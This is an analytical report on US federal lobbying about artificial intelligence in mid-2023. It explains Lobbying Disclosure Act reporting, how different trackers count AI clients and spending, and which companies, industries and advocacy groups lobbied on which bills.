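# US federal lobbying on AI, April to September 2023

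## What did lobbying disclosures have to report in 2023, and how is AI lobbying counted from them?

Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States grew quickly in 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger language model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Competing products followed, and members of Congress began to write bills to regulate the technology. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics, counted 129 organisations lobbying on AI in the first quarter of the year and 323 in the third, in *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall*. Its numbers come from reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 law that Congress amended in 2007 to make the reports quarterly. Counting AI lobbying means searching these reports for mentions of AI, because there is no separate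 report for it, so the result depends a good deal on what the law requires lobbyists to disclose.

### Who had to register

The LDA's basic unit is the lobbying contact, which the statute defines as an oral or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, a rule, an executive order, a government programme or contract, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Disclosure Act*). Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice-president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and the political appointees at the top of the agencies. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered.

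The client is whoever pays for the lobbying. A company that lobbies through its own employees is its own client. When a trade association lobbies, the client is the association, not its members, so an association with hundreds of member companies counts as one client.

A person is a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on lobbying over three months. Research and preparation for the contacts count as lobbying. Because the percentage is based only on work for that client, the test is easy for a consultant to meet and hard for a chief executive. A consultant who works ten hours for a client reaches 20 percent with two hours of lobbying, but an executive who works full time for a company does not reach it by flying to Washington twice.

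Both conditions have to hold for the same person. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes a law firm with two lawyers on one account. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials. The other spends 25 percent on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, no matter how much the client pays.

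A firm or employer must register within 45 days of hiring someone to make more than one contact, or of that person's second contact if that comes earlier, but only if the money involved exceeds a minimum. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the 2023 thresholds in *2023 Lobbying Disclosure* (2024). A lobbying firm had to register for a client that paid, or was expected to pay, more than $3,000 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation with in-house lobbyists had to register if it expected to spend more than $14,000 a quarter. The thresholds are adjusted for consumer prices and have risen since.

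After that, the filer must submit a report, called the LD-2, for every quarter until the registration ends, including quarters with little or no lobbying. Each report is due 20 days after the quarter ends, so the 2023 deadlines were 20 July for the second quarter (April to June) and 20 October for the third (July to September).

### What a quarterly report contains

BGR Government Affairs (2023), a Washington lobbying firm, filed a short LD-2 on the July deadline for its client Lucid Circuit, a California developer of AI microprocessors. The firm chose Defense as the general issue code. In the free-text box for specific issues, it wrote that it gave counsel and advocacy on AI microprocessors for defence, space and commercial uses. It named three lobbyists, on a form with a field for government posts they held in the previous 20 years, and reported lobbying the House, the Senate and the Department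 of Defense. It entered nothing under foreign entities, affiliated organisations or lobbyists' criminal convictions. It also left the income field empty, which would fit income of less than $5,000 from this client that quarter, because a firm may then tick a box instead of giving a figure.

The list of issue codes had none for AI, so defense was as close as the firm could get. Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady of the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, who reviewed lobbying data for 2020 to 2025, report in *Generative Influence* (2026) that AI filers picked a broader category and wrote AI into the free text. A filer can do this under several codes in the same filing. Another second-quarter filing, a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2023) from a lobbying firm on First Street in Washington, has nine codes, from the budget to transportation, and mentions AI under three: telecommunications, consumer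 issues, and science and technology. The science entry reads, in full, "Issues related to artificial intelligence."

Filers must describe the issue, and usually name the bill if there is one, but they don't have to state a position. OpenSecrets found that the American Civil Liberties Union, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce all reported lobbying on the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023. A reader can't tell from a bill number alone whether an organization supported the bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed.

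Spending is just as hard to assign to a single issue. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists reports its expenses. Each reports one sum for the quarter, covering every issue and rounded to the nearest $10,000. Under the House guidance, a fee of $5,700 is reported as $10,000. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, reported a single total of $19,080,000 for the last quarter of 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2024).

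Even that figure is not quite comparable with other clients' figures. The Chamber used an accounting option that replaces part of the LDA's definition of lobbying with the tax code's, which, unlike the LDA's, includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. An organisation's expenses must also include what it paid to outside firms and the share of its association dues that went to lobbying. Those firms and associations also report their own lobbying, so adding up all the reports counts some dollars twice.

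### Communications that stay out of the reports

The LDA has nineteen exceptions to the definition of a lobbying contact. Many concern matters remote from AI policy, such as church bodies, whistleblowers and individuals' benefit claims. Four matter a great deal for a year in which AI executives often spoke to officials in public or by invitation:

- testimony to a committee, subcommittee or task force of Congress, including material for the public record of a hearing;
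- information that someone provides in writing after a covered official has asked for specific information;
- speeches, articles and other material distributed to the public;
- written comments in a public proceeding, and other communications on its record.

The exception for written answers does not cover oral ones, so a private conversation with a senator about a bill can be a lobbying contact even if the senator began it. According to the guidance, an exempt communication still belongs to "lobbying activities" if it supports other contacts that do count. A registered company that prepares testimony and reuses it in meetings with congressional staff should therefore include the cost in its reported expenses, though the report would not list the testimony separately.

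A registrant must also report the cost of lobbying by employees who spend too little time on it to count as lobbyists. In an example from the guidance, a defence contractor's chief executive travels to Washington to see a covered official about a contract. The company, which is already a registrant, does not name the executive as a lobbyist, but it must include the trip's cost and the matching part of the executive's salary in the total on its LD-2.

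### Searching for the words

Lobbying disclosures have no issue code for AI, so every count begins with a text search. In these counts, an AI client is any client with at least one quarterly report that mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not the client makes or sells AI.

OpenSecrets searched disclosures for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands* (2024), an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Searching for only these two terms produces a low count because it misses clients that wrote only "machine learning" or "facial recognition", as well as clients that discussed AI when lobbying on a defence bill but listed only the bill's name.

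Cheng and Tanglis (2024) used a broader search for Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. They searched for "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", then removed false matches. "Autonomous" brings in carmakers and drone companies, some of which had lobbied on self-driving vehicles for years before ChatGPT. Including them raises the total but probably lowers the growth rate, because it also adds clients to earlier years. Cheng and Tanglis found 108 percent more clients in 2023 than in 2022, while a press headline they cite puts the rise in OpenSecrets' count at 185 percent. The two counts also differ in other ways, so the search terms may not explain the whole gap.

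The longest list is in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, a later analysis of reports from 2019 through 2025. Its 33 terms include "machine learning", "chatbot" and "GPU" (the type of chip that trains most AI models), but also "big data", "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses". These broader terms capture some lobbying that has little to do with AI as Congress debated it in 2023. Bloomberg Government counted only the income of lobbying firms and left out reports that organisations filed for themselves. This excludes in-house spending by the Chamber and every large technology company, so the dollar totals can be too low despite the long list.

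The Chamber's third-quarter report, another U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2023), shows how such searches can go wrong. Under aerospace it mentions a task force of the AIAA, a professional body for aerospace engineers, which a careless search for the letters "AI" would match. Under the automotive code the Chamber listed draft legislation on "automated vehicle technology", which none of the three lists would catch because they use "autonomous" or "self-driving" instead. The real matches are under copyright, patents and trademarks, where two of about fifty entries concern AI and intellectual property. The Chamber listed thirteen lobbyists and twelve government bodies for that code as a whole, so the report does not show how many of the lobbyists raised AI, or with how many of the bodies.

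Public Citizen searched for 2023 lobbyists twice with different terms, which gives an estimate of how much the wording matters. The earlier study found 2,136 individual lobbyists. For the 2026 report, Tanglis and O'Grady added data centres and a few other terms and found 2,210, about 3 percent more. In the 2025 data, 90 percent of the lobbyists they found had matched on the term "artificial intelligence" itself. Moderate changes to the search terms therefore have little effect on the number of lobbyists counted, and the choice of what to count matters more.

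Suppose a hospital association spends $2,000,000 on lobbying in a quarter. It has ten in-house lobbyists and pays $60,000 of the total to a lobbying firm, which assigns three more. The association and the firm each file a report with twenty issues, including "artificial intelligence in medical devices". Between them, the two reports list all thirteen lobbyists under the issue code that contains that line. The published counts would include the association as follows.

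| Count | Search terms | What it adds up | What the association contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets | Two | Clients; also their total lobbying spending | 1 client; $2,000,000 |
| Cheng and Tanglis | Four | Clients; also pairs of lobbyist and client | 1 client; 13 lobbyists |
| Bloomberg Government | 33 | Income of lobbying firms | $60,000 |

None of the dollar figures measures spending on AI lobbying. If the association had divided its effort evenly among its twenty issues, $100,000 would have gone to AI, but the filings don't support that split or any other. In the count of clients, the association counts the same as a start-up that lobbied only on AI. The American Medical Association is a real example. It spent $21.2 million on lobbying in 2023 and mentioned AI, but *AI Lobby Expands* estimates that AI accounted for only a small part of that spending.

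Public Citizen counts pairs of lobbyists and clients, so a contract lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times. The total is a reasonable measure of activity, but it overstates the number of people lobbying. Text searches are also biased, whatever terms they use, because filers choose their own wording. A client that had followed the same issue for years under "technology policy" could first be counted as an AI client in 2023 because it described the issue more specifically.

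### How far the reports can be trusted

GAO audits compliance with the LDA every year. For the 2023 audit, it drew a random sample of 98 quarterly reports from the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, so the audit covers the second quarter of 2023 but not the third. The sample represents 64,790 reports, all with at least $5,000 of income or expenses. GAO estimates that 97 percent of filers could document the income or expenses they reported, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

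In an estimated 7 percent of reports, the amount of money reported differed from the filer's documents by more than $10,000, and another 16 percent had smaller rounding errors. Filers amended 17 of the 98 reports after GAO contacted them, most often to correct the amount. Records of agency lobbying were weaker. Among the reports that listed contacts with federal agencies, 63 percent had documents for all of them and 19 percent for some.

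This supports the dollar totals fairly well but is weaker evidence for counts of AI lobbying. GAO's list of items it asked filers to document includes the money, the lobbyists' names, the chambers and agencies, and the issue codes. It does not include the free-text description, where filers mention AI.

GAO also did not look for people who should have registered but had not, because its mandate does not require this, and it did not test whether filers had reported all their lobbying. Some paid work on AI policy can legally go undisclosed. For example, Bloomberg Government reported that the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners advised the defence company TurbineOne on its AI messaging without being registered to lobby for it, so no LD-2 shows the fees.

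## How much did AI lobbying grow between April and September 2023?

The number of clients lobbying on AI rose by 150 percent over the six months, from 129 in the first quarter to 323 in the third. Spending is harder to measure, but the largest technology companies seem to have kept theirs about level. The 2023 counts in the table below come from an OpenSecrets article published on 4 January 2024, according to a footnote in Tanglis and O'Grady. Fourth-quarter reports were not due until later that month, so the series stops in September. The 2022 count comes from the TIME article *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall 2024).

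| Period | AI clients | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2022 | 158 | |
| First quarter of 2023 | 129 | |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 235 | up 106 (82 percent) |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 323 | up 88 (37 percent) |
| January to September 2023 | more than 350 | |

The three quarterly counts add up to 687, nearly twice the actual number of clients, because a client that mentioned AI in every quarter is counted three times. For the same reason, one quarter of 2023 isn't directly comparable with all of 2022. It is fairer to compare the more than 350 clients in nine months of 2023 with the 158 in all of 2022.

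If the nine-month total was only a little above 350, about 30 clients mentioned AI in the first half of the year but not in the third quarter, so most clients that took up the subject continued to mention it. More than 220 of the 350 had not mentioned AI in the first quarter, though some may have done so in 2022.

Growth was much slower before April. Izaguirre (2023) found just over 30 organisations that first mentioned AI in the last quarter of 2022 or the first quarter of 2023, in *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray*, a page of charts for Politico. OpenSecrets' count rose by more than three times that number in the second quarter of 2023 alone.

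Politico's total for the first quarter was nearly 140 filers (the groups in its chart add up to 138), slightly more than OpenSecrets' 129. An earlier OpenSecrets analysis, reported by the technology website The Internet Patrol, had 123. The starting point is therefore uncertain by about a dozen clients, which is small compared with a rise of 194.

### The year as a whole

Three sources give OpenSecrets totals for all of 2023 that differ by about 2 percent: 451 organisations in Henshall, 458 in Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and 460 in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story from 2024. None of the three explains the difference. The most likely cause is that OpenSecrets' data changed between counts, as late and amended reports came in and staff merged duplicate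 client names.

About half of the clients that lobbied on AI in 2023 first mentioned it that year between April and September. The total was more than 350 by September and about 450 by December, so up to 100 clients first appeared in the fourth quarter. Most of the year's clients, more than 330, had not lobbied on AI in 2022, according to OpenSecrets figures cited by Cheng and Tanglis.

Cheng and Tanglis' count for Public Citizen rose from 272 clients in 2022 to 566 in 2023. That is a much smaller percentage increase than in OpenSecrets' count, but the absolute increases were almost the same, at 294 clients for Public Citizen and 293 for OpenSecrets. Public Citizen's broader search found about 115 more clients than OpenSecrets' in each year. Nearly all of the difference in growth rates therefore comes from Public Citizen's larger starting count, and the increase itself was in lobbying that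 mentioned AI by name.

Public Citizen counted 270 clients lobbying on AI in 2019, and the number stayed between 262 and 297 until the end of 2022. Clients hired 1,552 lobbyists in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023, counting a lobbyist once for each client. If filers had been gradually relabelling old technology lobbying as AI, the number of clients would probably have risen before 2023, and it didn't. Filers could still have changed their wording suddenly after ChatGPT made the term fashionable.

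Cheng and Tanglis also counted lobbyists who approached the White House, counting each lobbyist once per client. The number grew from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. (The first figure matches OpenSecrets' 323 clients in the third quarter only by coincidence.) They write that the number rose sharply in every quarter but give no figures for the second and third, so it is unclear how much of the increase came before October, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The count may also be too high, since some of these lobbyists could have approached the White House about another subject under the same issue code.

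### The money

The sum most often quoted for 2023 is $957 million. As Cheng and Tanglis explain, this is what clients that lobbied on AI spent on lobbying about all issues over the full year. It includes the $48.6 million that the US Chamber of Commerce spent in the first nine months on subjects from taxes to aerospace. Tech Newsday's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI* (2024) describes the $957 million as spending on "issues including technology and AI", which is easy to misread as a figure for AI lobbying alone.

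This kind of total can grow without anyone spending more, because a large organisation's whole lobbying budget for the year is counted once it mentions AI in a single report. Izaguirre found that four of the ten largest spenders lobbied on AI in the first quarter. Cheng and Tanglis found that 15 of the top 20 did so over the full year.

The Internet Patrol gives OpenSecrets' first-quarter total as roughly $94 million. It calls this spending on AI-related issues, but it must be total lobbying spending too. OpenSecrets' article on the first nine months gives no such total for the second or third quarter. The first-quarter total averages about $760,000 per client, while the full-year total, spread across 451 clients, averages about $530,000 per client per quarter. The organisations that joined later in the year probably spent less per quarter on average, although some of the drop may come from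 clients that did not lobby in all four quarters.

The best evidence on spending within the six months covers the five largest technology companies. OpenSecrets reports that they spent $55.5 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2023. For the third quarter, Axios (2023) listed $5.1 million for Meta, $4.3 million for Amazon, $3 million for Google, $2.3 million for Microsoft and $1.8 million for Apple, a total of $16.5 million. That leaves $39 million for the first half of the year, an average of $19.5 million a quarter. By these figures, their third-quarter spending was 15 percent below that average, while the number of AI clients was still rising.

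Most of that fall is probably not real, because the two sources seem to cover different filings. Axios's (2025) full-year figures for 2023 add up to $67.7 million for the same five companies. If they had spent $55.5 million by September, only $12.2 million would remain for the fourth quarter. Meta and Amazon account for about $9.1 million of that, based on their nine-month totals in Roll Call's *Top groups’ lobbying spending drops in divided Congress* (2023). Google, Microsoft and Apple would then have spent a combined $3.1 million in the fourth quarter, down from $7.1 million in the third. More likely, OpenSecrets included subsidiaries or other related filings that Axios left out.

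Using only Axios' figures avoids the problem. The five companies spent $16.5 million in the third quarter, about 3 percent less than their $17.1 million average for the other three quarters of 2023. Axios rounded most of its figures to the nearest $100,000, which could account for much of the difference. Only Apple spent well below its average for the rest of the year. Meta spent about 7 percent more in the third quarter than its first-half average, based on Roll Call's nine-month total, and Amazon spent about 5 percent less than its own. The companies with the most money at stake in AI therefore spent about as much on lobbying as before, while the number of clients lobbying on AI rose by 37 percent in one quarter.

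They may still have lobbied more on AI, because a company can move existing staff from one subject to another without changing its total spending. The total can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spent $3.8 million in the third quarter, 142 percent more than in the first, in a year when Congress was considering a ban on the app.

Lobbying spending as a whole fell in 2023. Roll Call found that the biggest interest groups spent $199.3 million in the first nine months, about 16 percent less than a year earlier, and that eight of the top ten had cut their spending. Lobbyists attributed the drop to a divided Congress that was passing few large bills. Part of it may also be due to accounting, because the National Association of Realtors, the second-largest spender, includes campaign spending in its reports in election years such as 2022.

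Akin, BGR Group and Holland & Knight earned more from lobbying in the third quarter than in the second. Akin reported $14.3 million, its highest ever, and one of its partners partly credited AI. Brownstein earned less, though the co-chair of its government relations department said that AI was "creeping into various sectors" of its work. The firms had an interest in describing AI as a growing business, and none of them published its revenue from AI work.

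### After 2023

The number of AI clients kept growing, but more slowly. Tanglis and O'Grady repeated Public Citizen's count for later years using a slightly wider search, so their figures for 2022 and 2023 are a little higher than Cheng and Tanglis's.

| Year | AI clients | Individual lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 11 percent |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 17 percent |
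| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 24 percent |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 26 percent |

The number of clients lobbying on AI rose by 290 in 2023, 227 in 2024 and 203 in 2025. But the number of individual lobbyists grew slightly more in 2024 than in 2023, so the organisations that started in 2023 may have added lobbyists later.

Tech Edition reports that OpenSecrets' count of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024. It calls this a 141 percent increase, but the increase is 41 percent, since the new figure is 141 percent of the old one. ABC News has the count rising only from 460 to 462, but its story appeared before the November election, so it compared part of 2024 with all of 2023. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that by the middle of 2024 the number was already more than 20 percent above the 2023 total.

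The longest series on lobbying money is Bloomberg Government's tally of lobbying firms' income from clients for whom they mentioned AI. The firms received almost $420 million from 2019 through 2025, with nearly $300 million of that coming after the start of 2023 and almost $130 million in 2025 alone. That implies averages of about $30 million a year from 2019 to 2022 and about $85 million a year in 2023 and 2024. Like the $957 million, these sums include work on other issues, but they exclude in-house lobbying, so they can't be compared with it directly.

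The headline figure in Axios' review of 2024 exaggerates the growth in technology companies' lobbying. The review puts their spending at $85.6 million in 2024, up from $68 million in 2023, which would be a 26 percent rise. But the 2024 sum matches the total for all nine companies in the article, while the 2023 sum matches the total for the five largest alone. Spending by all nine rose 9 percent, from about $78.5 million to $85.6 million, and spending by the five largest rose 5 percent.

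Since then, lobbying spending has grown fastest among companies that barely lobbied in 2023. OpenAI reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023 but spent $260,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic spent $210,000 in the first nine months. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, both records, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years.

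Lobbying spending kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, the latest period reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Semafor, 2026). That was 16 percent more than it spent in the third quarter of 2023.

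## Who lobbied on AI, and what did they lobby on?

Most of the organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 were not technology companies. For their Public Citizen study, Cheng and Tanglis assigned each of 566 clients to one of 17 industries, according to its main business. Technology was the largest industry, with 17 percent of the clients and about a fifth of the lobbyists. The figures cover the full year, so they include clients that first mentioned AI after September.

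| Industry | Clients | Lobbyists | Lobbyists per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 99 | 699 | 7.1 |
| Advocacy | 63 | 425 | 6.7 |
| Financial services | 53 | 383 | 7.2 |
| Education | 53 | 156 | 2.9 |
| Transportation | 52 | 285 | 5.5 |
| Media | 43 | 235 | 5.5 |
| Defence and security | 30 | 168 | 5.6 |
| Health care | 28 | 179 | 6.4 |
| Manufacturing | 28 | 237 | 8.5 |
| Services and retail | 23 | 125 | 5.4 |
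| Pharmaceuticals | 23 | 139 | 6.0 |
| Consulting | 21 | 87 | 4.1 |
| Telecommunications | 15 | 140 | 9.3 |
| Labour unions | 12 | 79 | 6.6 |
| Research | 9 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Utilities and natural resources | 8 | 33 | 4.1 |
| Government | 6 | 17 | 2.8 |

Technology had a much larger share at the start of the year. In Izaguirre's chart of first-quarter filers, 67 of 138, or nearly half, were technology companies. Part of the difference comes from Public Citizen's broader search, which found roughly 115 extra clients. But even if all of them were outside technology, excluding them would raise the industry's share for the year to only 22 percent. Politico and Public Citizen may also have defined the industry differently. Still, most of the growth in 2023 probably came from outside technology.

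Some of those industries had their own reasons to lobby that year. Transportation clients lobbied mainly on self-driving vehicles, and House subcommittees held hearings on the subject on 26 July and 13 September, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The Pentagon was a growing customer for defence contractors, and in August it announced Replicator, a large programme for autonomous drones. The weapons company Anduril was among the 20 clients with the most AI lobbyists. A lobbyist at BGR Group told Roll Call that clients in many sectors were interested in AI, but attributed the firm's higher revenue to spending in health care, foreign policy and defence.

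Cheng and Tanglis found that 85 percent of the year's lobbyists worked for corporations or trade groups aligned with them. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, 81, followed by the software company Intuit with 64, Microsoft with 60, the Business Roundtable (an association of chief executives) with 42 and Amazon with 35. Only five of the top 50 clients did not represent corporate interests: the union federation AFL-CIO, AARP (which represents older Americans), the National Fair Housing Alliance and two hospitals. Cheng and Tanglis have doubts about one of the hospitals, the Mayo Clinic, because it has a ten-year partnership with Google and has tested the company's medical AI.

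These corporate lobbyists weren't all on the same side, however. Record companies and AI developers, for example, have conflicting interests in whether developers may train models on copyrighted music without paying for it.

Almost all the lobbyists approached Congress; 3,314 reported lobbying the Senate and 3,283 the House. In the executive branch outside the White House, the Department of Commerce drew the most lobbyists, 574, compared with 364 each for Health and Human Services and Homeland Security. As with the White House count, some of these lobbyists may have discussed only subjects other than AI with those departments.

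### The large technology companies and four bills

Members of Congress introduced at least 48 bills to regulate AI in 2023, according to a count by the Brennan Center for Justice that OpenSecrets cites. Neither chamber had voted on any of them by the end of the year. In the first nine months of 2023, Microsoft reported lobbying on at least 12 AI bills, Google on four, and Meta and Amazon on three each. Apple named no bills and reported only "Issues related to artificial intelligence and safety."

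Most of the AI bills Microsoft lobbied on probably first appeared in its reports after March. Its own first-quarter report to the U.S. Senate had 29 entries under the computer industry issue code. One was AI in general, "including Facial Recognition", and the only AI bill among the others was the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Outside firms lobbying for Microsoft could have named more bills.

The AI Labeling Act would have required AI-generated media to carry a "clear and conspicuous" notice that later users could not easily remove. Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced it on 27 July, according to *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan. Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied on it, as did the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Federation of Teachers and the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees,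 a union for stage and film crews.

OpenSecrets found that none of the three companies had publicly taken a position on the labelling bill. All three were working on labels of their own. Google promised to mark the output of its image generator as AI-made, Meta announced disclosure rules for political advertisements, and Microsoft co-founded a coalition that is developing a cryptographic record of where a file came from. This work could fit with either supporting or opposing the bill, because a company that already labels its output would lose little from a law requiring labels but might still prefer to write its own rules.

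The National AI Commission Act would have required much less of companies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced it in June. It would have created a 20-member commission to advise the government on AI. Microsoft and Google both lobbied on it.

Universities were more interested in the CREATE AI Act, which would have set up a national infrastructure for AI research, including public tools and datasets. Harvard, Princeton and Stanford lobbied on it, as did the AI developer Anthropic. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI publicly supported the bill, calling it "necessary to America's AI future" and arguing that it would help balance big technology companies' dominance of AI research.

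The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required the Federal Trade Commission to make companies assess the effects of algorithms that decide matters such as who gets housing, credit or education. Eleven Democratic senators supported it. Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lobbied on it. The ACLU had not commented on the bill but had called for laws that require "robust auditing" of algorithms, so it probably supported at least the bill's aim.

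Three of these four bills, at least in the form that Congress considered in 2023, came too late for the second-quarter reports. Senators introduced the labelling bill as S. 2691 in late July. The CREATE AI Act came no earlier, since it has a higher number, S. 2714, in *AI Research Report* (2023), a guide to AI legislation from the New England Council, a business association. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *AI Newsletter Q3 2023* (2023) reports that the Algorithmic Accountability Act returned to Congress in the third quarter, which explains why Microsoft gave no bill number for it in its first-quarter report.

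The number of AI clients had already risen by 82 percent in the second quarter, so many of the new clients must have been lobbying on AI in general, on other bills or on legislation that did not exist yet. The Chamber, for example, listed "potential legislation" on AI and intellectual property in its second-quarter report to the U.S. Senate.

### AI developers and investors

Companies that specialised in AI spent little on lobbying. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $210,000 in the first nine months of the year, less than half a percent of what the five largest technology companies spent. According to OpenSecrets, Anthropic lobbied for the CREATE AI Act and for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, including for AI.

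Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, increased its lobbying spending from $150,000 in the second quarter to $200,000 in the third, Axios reported. C3.AI, which sells AI software to businesses, spent $60,000 in the third quarter. Older companies that also sold AI products spent more in total that quarter: $3.2 million for Oracle, $1.6 million for IBM and $340,000 for Adobe.

The Canadian developer Cohere was another newcomer in 2023, according to Henshall. *Lobbying Arrangements*, part of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica's database of lobbying filings, lists Cohere under the issue code for copyright and patents. The entry describes its lobbying only as "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence", so the issue code is the one clue to what Cohere wanted to discuss.

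OpenAI reported no lobbying between April and September, although Politico wrote in June that the company planned to hire a chief congressional lobbyist. It registered in November, as *OpenAI registers to lobby* (Oprysko, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) reported on the 17th. According to the filings, the law firm DLA Piper had been lobbying for it since 2 October, just after the third quarter ended, and its first in-house lobbyist, Chan Park, since 3 October. The law allows 45 days to register, so DLA Piper's deadline was 16 November, the day before the news came out.

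DLA Piper's registration covers proposals and oversight affecting the safe development and deployment of AI, while Park's covers AI research and development. Park came from Microsoft, which listed him among its 14 lobbyists under the computer industry code in the first quarter.

OpenAI had professional help in Washington before October. DLA Piper was working with the company by the spring, when it helped chief executive Sam Altman prepare for his Senate testimony. That work would not have required the firm to register, since neither testimony nor preparing for it is a lobbying contact. That summer, OpenAI also joined Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in launching the Frontier Model Forum, a group that would engage with governments on AI policy. Axios, citing Reuters, reported that the forum itself did not plan to lobby.

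Marc Andreessen, who was a prominent opponent of AI regulation, co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sources disagree about when the firm began lobbying. Axios reported that it spent $120,000 in the third quarter and was "registering to lobby for the first time". But Izaguirre's chart, based on the Senate's database of filings, shows it spending $330,000 in the first quarter and lists it among groups that had recently begun to mention AI.

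The earlier date is right. The Senate's database lists first-quarter lobbying expenses for the company, so it can't have been new to lobbying in July. The earlier date also fits the company's 2023 total, which Axios later put at $950,000. If the company had begun in the third quarter with $120,000, it would have had to spend $830,000 in the fourth. Axios may have mistaken a registration by an additional lobbying firm, or by the company's own staff, for the company's first.

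### Creative industries, consumers and civil rights

The Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, and the subjects it listed included policies on the use of AI "for creative works". Other media businesses had begun lobbying on AI before April. Izaguirre's chart of recent newcomers includes Spotify, News Corporation, Discovery Communications and the Association of American Publishers. Most of them own or license large collections of copyrighted work, so they had reason to care about AI training early, though the chart does not give the wording of their lobbying disclosures.

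AARP spent $3.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than Google, and listed "age discrimination in hiring through AI" as one of its issues. The ACLU spent much less, $760,000 over nine months, but reported lobbying on six AI bills, twice as many as Meta or Amazon. The National Fair Housing Alliance also lobbied on discrimination by AI. These groups were concerned that employers, lenders and landlords were already using algorithms to make decisions, an issue that predates ChatGPT.

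The professional leagues for soccer, baseball, football, basketball and hockey also mentioned AI, as did Coca-Cola and Nike, according to Axios. Without the wording of their filings, it is hard to know whether they wanted to influence AI regulation or only followed it as one issue among many.

### Catastrophic risk

A few organisations lobbied because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One third-quarter filing in ProPublica's database reports lobbying the House and the Senate on "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence" and names the AI Labeling Act. The client was almost certainly the Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* includes a registration, covering the centre's lobbyist Jakub Kraus, that uses nearly the same phrase and names the same bill.

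The centre was lobbying well before October. Jason Green-Lowe's registration to lobby for it took effect on 14 July 2023, and Kraus's on 1 August. The centre's registration in its own name took effect only on 20 November, so relying on that registration alone would date its lobbying four months too late.

Unlike most filers, the Center for AI Policy made its general position clear by stating in its registration that it would support legislation to reduce these risks. Besides the labelling bill, its third-quarter filing lists a bipartisan framework for AI legislation from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. According to Inside Privacy, the framework called for a licensing body for certain sophisticated general-purpose AI systems. Licensing would be much more directly relevant to catastrophic risk than labels on AI-generated images, but in the third quarter it was still a proposal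 without a bill number.

The centre also hired outside lobbyists, including Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to two members of the House. Their registration, in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, mentions only "artificial intelligence and technology", so a search for "catastrophic" would miss it.

A second group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in San Francisco, registered to lobby effective 11 September 2023. It is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

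The Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, had been lobbying for longer than either group. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists bills ranging from a spending law for 2021 to a Senate spending bill for 2024. Most date from before 2023, so the institute was lobbying by 2022 at the latest. Its *FLI 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes its mission as steering transformative technologies "away from extreme risks". One of its lobbyists was Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group, who began lobbying for OpenAI at DLA Piper in October 2023.

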